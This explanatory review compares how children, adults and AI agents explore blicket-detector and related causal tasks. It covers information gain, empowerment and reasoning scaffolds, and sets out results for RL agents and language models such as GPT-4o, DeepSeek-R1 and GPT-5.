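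In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine made the same size of star whichever slot the narrator used, another made a star that matched the slot's size, and the third made stars of random sizes. If someone uses the slots equally often, the matching machine provides log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment. The other two provide none, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size of the star.

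The experimenters then added an extra-small slot to each of the three machines and asked for an extra-small star, and 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the slot on the matching machine. Participants also applied the pattern to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. When asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the matching one, while 20% of the children and about 7% of the adults chose the random one. (The paper prints 66.7% for the adults, which is impossible if 75% chose another machine.) When the question was about having more things to play with, 59% of the adults still chose the matching machine, but the children split about evenly among all three.

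The second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults picked the one correct slot out of eight. The results for an extra-bright star were similar.

Both age groups could evidently tell which machine, and which feature of a machine, they could control. It is less clear whether they explore in order to gain control. Most questions required a particular product, and a controllable machine is the obvious way to get one. The question about play came closest to free exploration, and on that question the children showed no preference for the matching machine. Participants also didn't choose their evidence. In the first study they watched a demonstration.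 In the second they had to place three stars in each of six slots, so everyone ended up with the same 18 tests.

Yiu and colleagues prefer empowerment to information gain partly because of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks information gets stuck watching static. Agents that seek novelty or surprise do have this problem, but expected information gain, as defined above, avoids it if the learner's hypotheses all treat the static as random, because watching more of it can't favour one hypothesis over another. The drawback of empowerment as a measure of experimenting is that it can stay the same when there is nothing left to find out. A learner who fully understands a blicket detector can still switch it on and off at will, so its empowerment stays at 1 bit.

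### Where information gain can mislead

Expected information gain depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose a learner has never considered AND rules and the true rule is A AND B. It tests A and then B, and both fail. Of the seven rules it knows about, only "C alone" is left, so every further test appears to be worth 0 bits. That includes testing A and B together, the only pair that would light the machine and let the learner discover its mistake.

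Rainforth and colleagues describe the same danger in real experiments, where a system with the wrong model can keep repeating similar tests and collect poor data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the problem as a game against nature, in which the experimenter plans for the true process to differ from the assumed one, up to a set limit.

Researchers who score other people's tests can make this mistake too. A child may try object A in two different places on the box to see whether its position matters. The second try is worthless by the 11-rule count, but it is a sensible test of her own idea.

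The starting probabilities matter as well. Coenen and colleagues discuss another of Wason's tasks, in which people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and have to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logically, they should turn over the A and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people turn over the 2 instead of the 7. In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that the 2 has a higher expected information gain than the 7 if vowels and even numbers are rare and the alternative hypothesis is that letters and numbers are unrelated. Whether turning over the 2 counts as a mistake or a good test therefore depends on the researcher's assumptions. Coenen and colleagues note that researchers using this approach have often adopted assumptions that make people's behaviour look reasonable.

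Another weakness of the oracle is that it looks only one move ahead. Suppose A is on the machine and has just lit it. In the three-object game, adding B, adding C and removing A are all worth 0 bits, because each move would have the same result under all four remaining rules. The oracle therefore has to choose among them arbitrarily. Yet if the learner adds B and then removes A, the second move is worth a full bit. Rainforth and colleagues call this approach greedy and describe newer methods that train a program beforehand to maximize the total gain over a series of tests.

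Finally, a learner can gain information by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues track progress with the formula

progress = (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of hypotheses at the start and *n* the number left. With eight objects and 32 moves, the random program reached an average of 0.94 under OR and 0.88 under AND. These figures sound better than they are, since they leave about 30 and 60 hypotheses out of roughly 500. The researchers also report how much of the remaining distance an agent covers beyond the random program, so that an agent no better than chance scores 0. This corrects for luck on average, but it can't show why an agent made any particular move. For that, a study has to vary what there is to learn and see whether the agent's choices change, as Cook and her colleagues did with the beads.

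## How were children's tasks first given to machines?

Researchers first gave children's exploration tasks to machines between 2020 and 2023. Most agents did badly, but those scores are now out of date. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 could play the four-object game in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* and identify both the blickets and the rule in 22 of 24 games with an AND rule and all 24 with an OR rule. The early studies are still useful because they show how a child's task changes when researchers adapt it for a machine.

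### Children in a maze built for machines

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, began by bringing children into DeepMind Lab, software that generates three-dimensional mazes for training reinforcement learning agents. Four- and five-year-olds moved through a maze with a custom controller, which gave them the same four movements an agent would have. An article about the project, also titled *Exploring exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and Chan, 2020), explains that psychologists mostly watched children explore freely, whereas AI researchers mostly gave agents a goal. That made children and agents hard to compare.

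Each child explored a maze for three minutes without a goal, then searched for a gummy sweet in a maze with the same layout. The group that explored least had seen about 22% of the maze and took 95 steps on average to find the sweet. The group that explored most had seen about 71% and took 66 steps. The researchers suggest that these children had built a fuller mental map, but greater skill with the controller could also explain why they saw more and found the sweet sooner. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers blocked the direct route.

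The researchers also compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a method that follows one path to a dead end and then returns to the last untried branch. The choices matched the method 90% of the time when the children explored freely and 96% of the time when they looked for the sweet. The measure is generous because a child facing several unvisited branches matches the method whichever one she takes.

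Despite its title, the paper reports no results from trained agents, only an expectation that most of them would search less systematically. Lidayan, Du and colleagues later compared people with trained agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft (*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 2025). People played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim, while agents trained for a million steps. Adults scored higher on every measure of exploration than the agents whose only reward was a built-in bonus for exploring.

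Both studies measured how much of a world a player discovers. A player can do well on this measure without isolating a cause, which a blicket detector task requires.

### The blicket detector goes online

For their 2022 study, Kosoy and colleagues tested 85 children, mostly four- and five-year-olds, at a science museum. The children first watched videos of two machines. About half saw that one machine followed an AND rule and the other an OR rule, while the rest saw videos that left the rules ambiguous. The experimenter then introduced a third machine with three new objects, explained that it could work like either of the others, and asked the child to figure out how it worked and make it go.

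The table gives the average for each group. A "check" means pressing the button that tests whatever is on the machine.

| Videos showed | Rule of the third machine | Checks | Different combinations | Seconds to first light | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | AND | 12.7 | 5.4 | 24 | 165 |
| Both rules | OR | 15.4 | 5.4 | 12 | 192 |
| Ambiguous evidence | AND | 12.2 | 3.9 | 22 | 209 |
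| Ambiguous evidence | OR | 9.0 | 3.7 | 12 | 182 |

The children kept testing for minutes after they had made the machine light up, so they were not playing only for the light. But the experimenter encouraged them, and kept asking whether they wanted to try something else until they said no.

Of the children who had seen both rules, 71% collected enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of those who had seen ambiguous evidence. Knowing which rules were possible apparently helped them choose better tests. But children did not always use the evidence they collected correctly. In every group, they were more likely to call an object a "blicket" if it was one, but they made many mistakes, and only those who had seen both rules and then used an OR machine did clearly better than the rest.

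The researchers compared the children with two programs that started with the 11 possible rules. One always chose the test with the highest expected information gain and needed 3.72 tests on average. The other planned ahead and needed 3.55, the lowest possible average, because at best five of the rules take three tests and the other six take four.

Children who had seen ambiguous evidence tried slightly more combinations than the planning program needed, but two-thirds of them didn't settle the question. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering possibilities the programs ignored. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and roughly one in six checked the empty machine. Some repeated a test as if to see whether the machine was reliable. Their explanation is plausible, but a child who had forgotten a result, or who put the objects back without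 thinking about their order, would have produced the same record.

### Trained agents and unfamiliar rules

The 2022 study didn't train any agents, partly because it wasn't clear what to reward. An agent rewarded for lighting the machine would learn to put all three objects on it every time, and would never need to explore.

In a companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for their answers instead. An agent could test objects for up to 25 steps and choose when to start a quiz about which objects were blickets. It gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

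The researchers trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, for up to 3 million steps. The agents did well when training covered every arrangement of blickets and rules, particularly if they had a memory. They did poorly on arrangements held out of training. They could quickly tell whether an unfamiliar machine followed an AND or an OR rule, but not which objects were blickets. The researchers conclude that the agents had mostly memorized the arrangements they had practised on. They add that the handful of arrangements available may have been too few to learn a general method from.

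The study also included agents that learned by imitating recordings of other agents. One kind, called a decision transformer, learns which actions tend to precede a high reward. It scored an average of 0.16 out of 3 after learning from random agents, largely because they usually started the quiz almost at once. When the researchers forced the random agents to explore for 15 steps first, the score rose to 2.37. Recordings of the trained A2C and PPO agents produced scores of only 0.14 to 0.74. The decision transformer could therefore learn to answer the quiz from recordings that contained enough evidence, but the recordings of the trained agents didn't contain enough exploration. The researchers didn't report how the imitation agents did on held-out arrangements.

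The language models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, read about the machines instead of exploring them. They were given a description of the two demonstration machines and a full set of results from a third, then had to name the third machine's blickets and say which demonstration machine it resembled. When the descriptions revealed both rules, the models chose the right machine in five of six cases, but they named exactly the right blickets in only three of those five. GPT-3 often included objects that belonged to the other machines.

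When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the models named exactly the right blickets in one of six cases. The question about the rule had no correct answer in these cases, but the models expressed no uncertainty. This is thin evidence because the researchers report only one answer for each combination of model, prompt and condition.

### ACRE: judging evidence from pictures

Researchers in computer vision had meanwhile adapted the blicket detector differently. *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contains 30,000 problems made from computer-generated images. In each problem, an AI system sees six images of objects on a machine that is either lit or dark. It then answers "on", "off" or "undetermined" to four questions about whether other objects or combinations would light the machine. The machine always follows an OR rule, and the system never chooses which objects to test.

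There are four types of questions. In the table, the "counting program" evaluates an object only by how often it appeared on a lit machine. The "best system" uses a neural network to recognize the objects and a separate program to infer causes.

| Question type | Example | Right answer | Counting program | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A alone lights the machine. Will A light it? | on | 89% | 92% |
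| Indirect | A and B light it together, but A alone does not. Will B? | on | 99% | 69% |
| Screening-off | A alone lights it, as do A and B together, but B alone does not. Will B? | off | 7% | 85% |
| Backward-blocking | A alone lights it, as do A and B together. Will B? | undetermined | 2% | 12% |

The last two types of question are a good control against answering by association. In both, B has been on a lit machine, but A is enough to explain the light. The counting program fails almost completely on these questions, so a system that passes them must be doing something other than counting.

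Neural networks without the separate program answered between 33% and 44% of all questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. The best system reached 66%, but it answered all four questions in a problem correctly only 27% of the time. It was weak at recognizing when the evidence left the answer open, which an experimenter must do to see that another test is worthwhile.

Soon afterwards, a revised version of *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) described a neural network called Aloe that beat the earlier systems on almost every question type and did far better on backward-blocking. Its success showed that neural networks could learn more than association, but this work still involved no experimenting.

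### IVRE: choosing the tests as well

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty*, let agents choose tests in a similar visual world called IVRE. Each game has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets, so there are 255 possible sets of blickets. The agent first sees the results of four random combinations. At each step, it reports which objects it thinks are blickets and picks any combination to test next. The game ends when its answer is completely right or after ten steps. The agent gains 20 points for solving the game and loses one for each wrong answer, with a further adjustment for how closely its beliefs fit the evidence so far. The machine always follows an OR rule.

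| Player | Games solved |
|---|---|
| People | 98% |
| Search program, testing the most uncertain object | 84% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent, given symbols | 46% |
| Search program, testing random combinations | 34% |
| GPT-4, given text | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, given text | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning agents, given images | under 1% |

The most useful comparison is between the two search programs, because they differed only in how they chose tests. Both were given the machine's OR rule and kept track of every set of blickets that fitted the results. Choosing tests carefully rather than at random raised the success rate from 34% to 84%. A random combination usually contains a blicket, so an OR machine lights up and the test reveals little.

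The reinforcement learning agents had a similar problem. The best of them typically tested three to five objects at once in the early steps, and Xu and colleagues also observed repeated tests. It solved some games without running any tests, and the researchers suspect it relied on regularities it had picked up in training. One reinforcement learning agent solved 32% of the larger games but 90% of those with seven objects and at most three blickets.

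IVRE doesn't show how agents compare with children, because it tested no children. Its 54 human participants were from Peking University.

### LaMDA reads about the machine

In 2023, Kosoy and colleagues turned 12 classic developmental psychology experiments into written questions for LaMDA. They ran each one ten times, and raters scored the answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks but 1.34 on causal ones. On the task based on Lucas and colleagues' study, its scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.12. In one reply, it said the "zerpda" was a bright blue wig.

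LaMDA did better with familiar kinds of cause. It scored 3.42 on a toy in which one gear pushed another, but 2.02 when two gears had to push each other. The researchers suggest that it was drawing on the causal relationships most often described in text, and that learning about new ones may require exploring the physical world. The study only weakly supports the second suggestion, because LaMDA's low scores show that it couldn't interpret the evidence it was given, and it had no chance to gather its own. GPT-5 has since done well in a blicket game played entirely through text.

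LaMDA's only perfect score was on a version of the task with helpful and unhelpful puppets. In a replication of that task, 37 laboratories failed to find that infants prefer the helpful puppet. The original studies inferred infants' preferences from their behaviour, whereas LaMDA only had to say which character it preferred. Answers that favour the helpful character are easy to find in ordinary text.

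### What changes in translation

**Objects become symbols or words**, which makes the task easier. In IVRE, reinforcement learning agents solved almost no games with images but up to 46% with symbols. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) similarly replaced the images in *ACRE* with written descriptions. A description might mention an object's colour and shape but not where it sits on the machine, so the agent has fewer irrelevant possibilities to consider.

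In the machine versions, agents give commands instead of handling objects, which makes each test easier to carry out. In the companion study, an agent could place several objects at once, and the machine then checked the result and cleared itself. But this is also a different kind of task, because an agent can only choose from tests that a programmer has provided. The preschoolers who stood a glued pair of beads on end, by contrast, invented a test that nobody had shown them.

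**The agent may learn in advance which rules are possible.** Children in the online study were more than twice as likely to collect enough evidence after seeing both rules, which suggests that this is a large advantage. In IVRE, the instructions for GPT-4 said that up to four objects could activate the machine. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, the experimenters told people about the two types of rule only after they had finished exploring.

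**The agent receives a full record of past results.** A child has to remember what happened, and some children in the first blicket study misremembered, so a written record makes the task easier. If the record already contains all the evidence, the agent has nothing to investigate, and the task tests only how it reasons from that evidence. For example, *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for training language models, includes a version of ACRE that explains blickets, lists the earlier results and asks about one more combination.

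**The agent may find out whether its guesses are right.** IVRE ends as soon as the agent answers correctly, and GPT-4 received a message after each wrong answer. This makes the task easier because the agent can rule out an answer without testing any objects. Children in the blicket studies got feedback only from the machine.

**The agent may practise on the task.** Children in the online study saw two short demonstrations, while agents in the companion study could play up to 120,000 training games. Practice makes familiar arrangements easier, but an agent can memorize them, so it needs to be tested on held-out arrangements. The agents' task was harder in one way, because they started without a four-year-old's years of experience with objects.

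Machines are given an instruction or a reward in place of curiosity, which makes their task different in kind from the children's, although the contrast isn't absolute. The children in the online study also had instructions, unlike those Schulz and Bonawitz left alone with two toys. But the online group could still pursue their own questions, such as whether the order of the objects mattered. An agent trained only to score well on a quiz has no reason to run a test that won't improve its score, so its behaviour can't show whether it would investigate anything unprompted.

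## How well do language model agents explore the blicket detector?

A blicket game shows how well a language model agent chooses tests and interprets the results. Models from 2024 and early 2025 had trouble with both when the machine followed an AND rule. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved AND games more often than human adults did.

Most of the evidence on the earlier models comes from the text game that GX-Chen and colleagues built. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. Each object had a 90% chance of starting on the floor and otherwise started on the machine. The agent had up to 32 moves before a quiz about which objects were blickets. A game counted as solved only if every answer was right, so random guessing would solve 1 in 16 games with four objects and 1 in 256 with eight.

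The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's QwQ. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

All the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and they generally did worse under AND than under OR. Asking a model to plan, criticize its own plan or reason step by step did not remove the gap. Describing blickets as having "blicketness" inside them, which makes people more open to AND rules, did not remove it either. The InfoGain Oracle did not have this problem.

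### How much the models found out

The models struggled partly because of the tests they chose. The table converts the study's progress scores into the average number of hypotheses, out of 512, that remained at the end of an eight-object game.

| Explorer | Left under OR | Left under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| Random program | 30 | 64 |
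| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 104 |

GPT-4o explored almost perfectly under the OR rule but left many possibilities open under the AND rule. DeepSeek-R1 did no better under AND than the program that moved objects at random, and GPT-4o mini did worse than it under both rules. Results varied a lot from game to game, and a few games in which an agent learned very little can considerably raise the average number of possibilities left open.

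The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because the random program always used all 32 moves and the models could stop sooner, though nothing forced them to. In a set of AND games recorded for a later test, GPT-4o stopped after 19 moves on average.

The four-object game is a much weaker test of exploration, because 32 random moves ruled out all but about two of the 32 hypotheses. An agent that made enough moves hardly needed to choose them well.

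Agents that wrote longer answers in the final quiz tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30 between length and accuracy. Information gain correlated much more strongly with accuracy (0.76), but a stronger model might both explore better and reason better from whatever it found, so this doesn't show that better tests would have led to better answers.

### Poor tests or poor reasoning?

To separate the two problems, the researchers gave four of the models finished records of eight-object games and asked only for the answers. The records came from GPT-4o, the oracle, the random program and a program that favoured whichever objects it had moved least. If a model fails with the oracle's record, poor tests can't be the reason, because that record rules out every hypothesis but one.

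Under the AND rule, all four models answered better from the oracle's records than from GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had been making them lose games. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR, although the evidence was conclusive in both cases.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the clearest gap between interpreting tests and choosing them. It drew nearly perfect conclusions from good tests, but under the AND rule its own tests were no more informative than random moves.

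The models' written reasoning gives an idea of what went wrong, although GX-Chen and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In one AND game, objects 2 and 5 were the blickets. GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had lit the machine by itself, which had never happened, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket.

In another AND game, the blickets were objects 5 and 7. By its own account, DeepSeek-R1 put object 0 on the machine and then added objects 1 to 7 one at a time. The light came on only when it added 7. It took 7 off, put it back, and concluded that 7 was probably the only blicket. If those were its only tests, 128 rules still fit the results. Of these, 127 were AND rules with at least two blickets, but the model chose the one rule in which 7 was the only blicket. Removing object 5 while the other objects stayed on the machine would have turned the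 light off and shown that this rule was wrong.

### Do models share an adult habit?

GX-Chen and colleagues call this preference for OR rules a "disjunctive bias" and suspect that models learned it from text written by adults. To compare models with people, they converted Lucas and colleagues' procedure into text, including the question about the object that had failed three times by itself.

Even after AND training, most of the eight models compared tended to say this object was not a blicket, as adults usually do but four-year-olds usually do not.

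The models therefore resemble adults in how they answer one question about evidence that somebody else collected. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that similar answers don't imply similar thinking, and they haven't tested whether the training text causes the resemblance.

Models don't pick up every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) examined judgments about two independent causes of the same effect. For example, if a burglar alarm goes off, learning that the wind was strong makes a burglar a less likely explanation. People often lower their estimate of the burglar's likelihood too little, and tend to treat the presence of one cause as a sign of the other. Most models lowered their estimates more than people did and treated the causes as independent. If the OR preference comes from human text, it is still unclear why models picked it up but mostly didn't pick up these two biases.

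GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models' exploration with that of the children in Kosoy and colleagues' online study. With three objects, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under an OR rule than under an AND rule, while the children explored about as much under either. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as another effect of the models' bias. It could equally reflect efficiency, since a learner who starts with single objects can stop sooner under an OR rule. The children may have kept going because an experimenter encouraged them to continue.

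### Adults who choose their own tests

The idea that adults are biased towards OR rules came from studies in which an experimenter chose the tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* let adults choose their own tests. The researchers recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 online and gave them a machine with four objects, two of which could activate it. They called these two "nexioms" to avoid associations with blickets.

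The participants formed three groups of 102, and half of each group had a machine with an AND rule. Active explorers tested any combinations they liked and decided when to stop. Each observer watched one active explorer's tests and their results. Proposers thought up their own tests but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead. Everyone then said which objects were nexioms and chose between descriptions of the two rules. With an AND machine, the groups did as follows.

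| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Of the 51 active explorers with an AND machine, 34 got both the objects and the rule right. Another 16% chose the right rule but the wrong objects, which suggests they realized the machine needed a combination but couldn't work out which one. With an OR machine, 48 of 51 got both right.

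Adults can evidently find AND rules, so their preference for OR is not a fixed limit on what they can learn. But choosing the tests probably doesn't account for all of the contrast with the study by Lucas and colleagues, in which the test results fitted either rule and so never contradicted an adult who expected OR. The observers in the new study didn't choose any tests either, and 69% of them picked the AND rule. They had better evidence, and someone had just told them that an AND rule was possible. (A person who guessed would still have been right half the time.)

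Comparing active explorers with observers is the best way to measure the benefit of choosing one's own tests, because each observer saw the same evidence as an active explorer. Active explorers were 24 percentage points better at identifying the objects, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They were also 13 points better at identifying the rule, but with only 51 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people learn more when they can test the hypotheses they have in mind. Observers may also have paid less attention because someone else was running the tests.

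The proposers' results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that planning a test does little good unless the planner sees its outcome. Yet proposers did far worse than observers, who planned nothing, so something must have hindered them. Their success rate in identifying the objects was 12%, not much better than the 6% expected from random yes-or-no answers. Suppose a proposer suggests testing one object, and the light comes on because an active explorer tested two others. She could easily misremember the light as the result of her own test. The proposers' scores may therefore reflect confusion about which test produced which result, as well as not seeing the results of the tests they proposed.

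### GPT-5 and the adults

Six models also explored the four-object machine for themselves. Each played 24 games under each rule, four with each of the six possible pairs of nexioms. The table compares the models with the active explorers. A game was "fully right" if the player identified both the objects and the rule.

| Player | Fully right under AND | Fully right under OR | Average tests in fully right AND games |
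|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

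GPT-5 was more accurate than the adults under both rules, and GPT-5 mini was about as accurate as the adults. The other four models did much worse than the adults under AND. Every model solved fewer AND games than OR games, but for GPT-5 the difference was only two games. When models got the objects wrong, they usually misjudged just one.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their output less random, so four games with the same pair of nexioms provide less information than four independent games would.

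*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* nevertheless concludes that the models lag behind the "top-performing" people on AND rules. The researchers selected these people, six for each rule, because they got everything right, so no model could have beaten their 100% accuracy. GPT-5's best games, selected the same way, would also score 100%.

The six people with an AND machine needed 8.5 tests on average, while GPT-5 needed 10.4. This comparison may also be unfair. Thirty-four people met the stated standard under AND, so the researchers must have used some further criterion to pick the six. If they picked the most efficient people, the low average would again be a result of the selection.

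A simple routine provides a better yardstick for the number of tests. The learner first tries each of the four objects alone, which identifies all the nexioms under an OR rule. If no object works alone, the learner then tests the four sets of three. Each set leaves out one object, and the machine stays dark if that object is a nexiom. The routine therefore takes four tests under OR and eight under AND.

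The adults who solved the AND machine used about three tests more than that, and GPT-5 used about two more. The extra tests weren't necessarily wasteful. Nobody had told the adults that only two kinds of rule were possible, so a careful person might also have checked whether, say, any two objects would work. DeepSeek reasoner and o4-mini averaged eight tests or fewer in the AND games they got right, but they got most of those games wrong, so the low average is little evidence of skill.

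The paper also claims that models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. It reports no games in which a model watched someone else's tests, so it can't support the claim with the comparison it used for people. In the earlier study, GPT-4o did better on AND games with the oracle's tests than with its own, but the oracle's tests were also more informative.

GPT-5 is the newest model in either study, and much stronger models have come out since. Four-object games may now be too easy to distinguish among them. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, every agent solved the standard AND and OR games in every run. The eight-object game requires more careful exploration, so it would be a more useful test of current models.

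### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model only needs to think for longer, as GPT-5's success might suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low, medium and high effort in the eight-object game. Under AND, the models eliminated hypotheses more slowly at high effort than at low or medium effort. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: longer reasoning may strengthen the models' initial preference for OR, or training on problems with checkable answers may have made the models too specialized.

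Jhaveri and colleagues found a more favourable effect in smaller models. Their blicket games had four or eight objects, two or three blickets, and an AND, OR or XOR rule. (Under XOR, or "exclusive or", either of two blickets lights the machine but both together don't.) For 45 rounds, the agent alternated between guessing the answer and testing any combination of objects. One right guess at any point counted as success, so these scores are not comparable with those from the other studies.

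The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The last column gives results when the agent also received a prompt called Think-in-Opposites, which instructs it to pick one property of its previous test and design a new test that is opposite in that respect.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with the prompt |
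|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 57% | 86% |

Larger models did better. Reasoning helped the two smaller models a great deal, but it helped the largest only when that model also had the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, solved 78% of games without reasoning, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama solved 41%. The prompt made little consistent difference to models that didn't reason.

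The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under this prompt in a different puzzle, Wason's game of guessing a rule about three numbers. After this training, both did better at the blicket game without the prompt, though not as well as with it. Some of what they learned about choosing tests therefore carried over.

Reasoning may give mixed results because it helps a model interpret evidence more than it helps the model choose what to test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in a game with four buttons. Each press showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the 90% button.

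The researchers calculated how often a player would have been right if it had drawn the best possible conclusion from its button presses. Any amount by which the player's actual score fell below this was due to poor inference, and any amount by which an ideal player's score exceeded it was due to poor choice of buttons. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choices by only 3.0. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose buttons less well than people did.

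DeepSeek-R1 had the same strengths and weaknesses in the blicket game. Some newer models also choose measurements poorly when results are noisy. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick one option from a set after measuring some of them. In 78% of runs on one task, it picked an option it had measured only once, compared with 2% for a fixed rule.

### Eliminating hypotheses with small programs

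GX-Chen and colleagues tried a different remedy, making the agent keep an explicit list of hypotheses. They reasoned that a model that prefers OR rules may never seriously consider the correct AND rule.

1. The model writes a number of different hypotheses, each as a short computer program. Given the objects on the machine, the program predicts whether the light is on. One program might predict light only when objects 0 and 7 are both there.
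2. Ordinary software runs every program on all the results so far and discards any that gets one wrong.
3. The model sees the surviving hypotheses and chooses a move intended to disprove some of them. The software then checks the list against the new result.
4. If no hypotheses survive, the model writes more.
5. In the final quiz, the model sees which hypotheses have survived and which have failed.

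The list treats all its hypotheses as equally likely, even those the model was less likely to generate. A list of 16 hypotheses represents 4 bits of uncertainty and a list of 96 about 6.6 bits, compared with 9 bits for all 512. A longer list therefore makes it harder for the model to settle too early on the explanation it was most likely to generate.

The researchers tried lists of 16, 32, 64 and 96 hypotheses in the eight-object game. Longer lists led to better exploration and more correct answers, and the agent no longer did worse under AND than under OR. GPT-4o's tendency to explore less under OR also became much weaker.

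However, the procedure may have helped partly just by giving away the two possible rules. Its instructions for writing hypotheses told the model to consider only rules that require either one blicket or all of them, whereas the ordinary agent knew only that the machine followed "some hidden rule". Knowing the possible rules apparently helped the children in the online study. Giving the ordinary agent the same hint would show how much of the improvement comes from the hint.

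The software also took over work that the model had been doing badly. GPT-4o had recalled a result incorrectly in one of the AND games, but a program that checks each hypothesis against the full record can't make that mistake. The results therefore show that a better scaffold can make an agent a better experimenter, but not that the model itself has lost its bias toward OR rules.

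## Do agents revise their assumptions when the evidence stops fitting?

In a standard blicket game, a learner who knows the possible rules can eliminate them as results come in. But suppose objects A and B together light the machine three times, and on the fourth try it stays dark. No OR or AND rule predicts that. The learner now needs an explanation that wasn't among the original rules. For example, the rule may have changed, the machine may be unreliable, or the order of the objects may matter.

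Bayes' rule can't supply the new idea. It only shifts probability among the hypotheses already in the learner's hypothesis space, so one outside the space never gains any. If the hypotheses allow no errors, the four results eliminate them all. If they allow a few errors, the learner settles on whichever fits least badly. In either case, the learner has to change the hypothesis space to reach the new idea.

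### A rule that changes without warning

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, by John Alderete and three colleagues at Amigo AI, tests whether an agent can revise its assumptions when the evidence stops fitting them. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its instructions explained the AND and OR rules. It scored 100% on the standard game. Earlier models had struggled with AND rules, but many of them had to think of the AND rule themselves, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

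The researchers then made three harder games without changing the instructions. In one, the rule changes partway through. In another, A and B light the machine only if A goes on first. In the third, the right pair works only 70% of the time.

An episode of the game with the changing rule could go like this:

1. The agent tries A alone and then B alone. The machine stays dark both times.
2. It puts A and B on together, and the machine lights.
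3. It takes A off (dark) and puts it back (lights).
4. It takes B off (dark) and puts it back (lights). This is the third light, and the rule silently changes to "C alone".
5. It tries A and B again, and the machine stays dark.
6. It tests the other objects one at a time and finds that C lights the machine.

The answer "A AND B" is right if the agent stops after step 3 but wrong after step 4, even though every result the agent has seen by then supports it.

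### What the scaffold added

Alderete and colleagues compared a plain agent with two that had extra scaffolding. One had a "context graph", which divides the game into four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. At every step, the model receives the goal of its current stage and some advice, and can move on or go back.

The other agent had the graph plus "dynamic behaviors", monitors that can add stages to it. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the latest messages and scores how well they match a described situation, such as a rule working several times and then failing. If the score is high enough, the scaffold adds a stage for investigating the change and sends the agent a message that the rule appears to have changed. The agent therefore doesn't have to think of the missing hypothesis itself.

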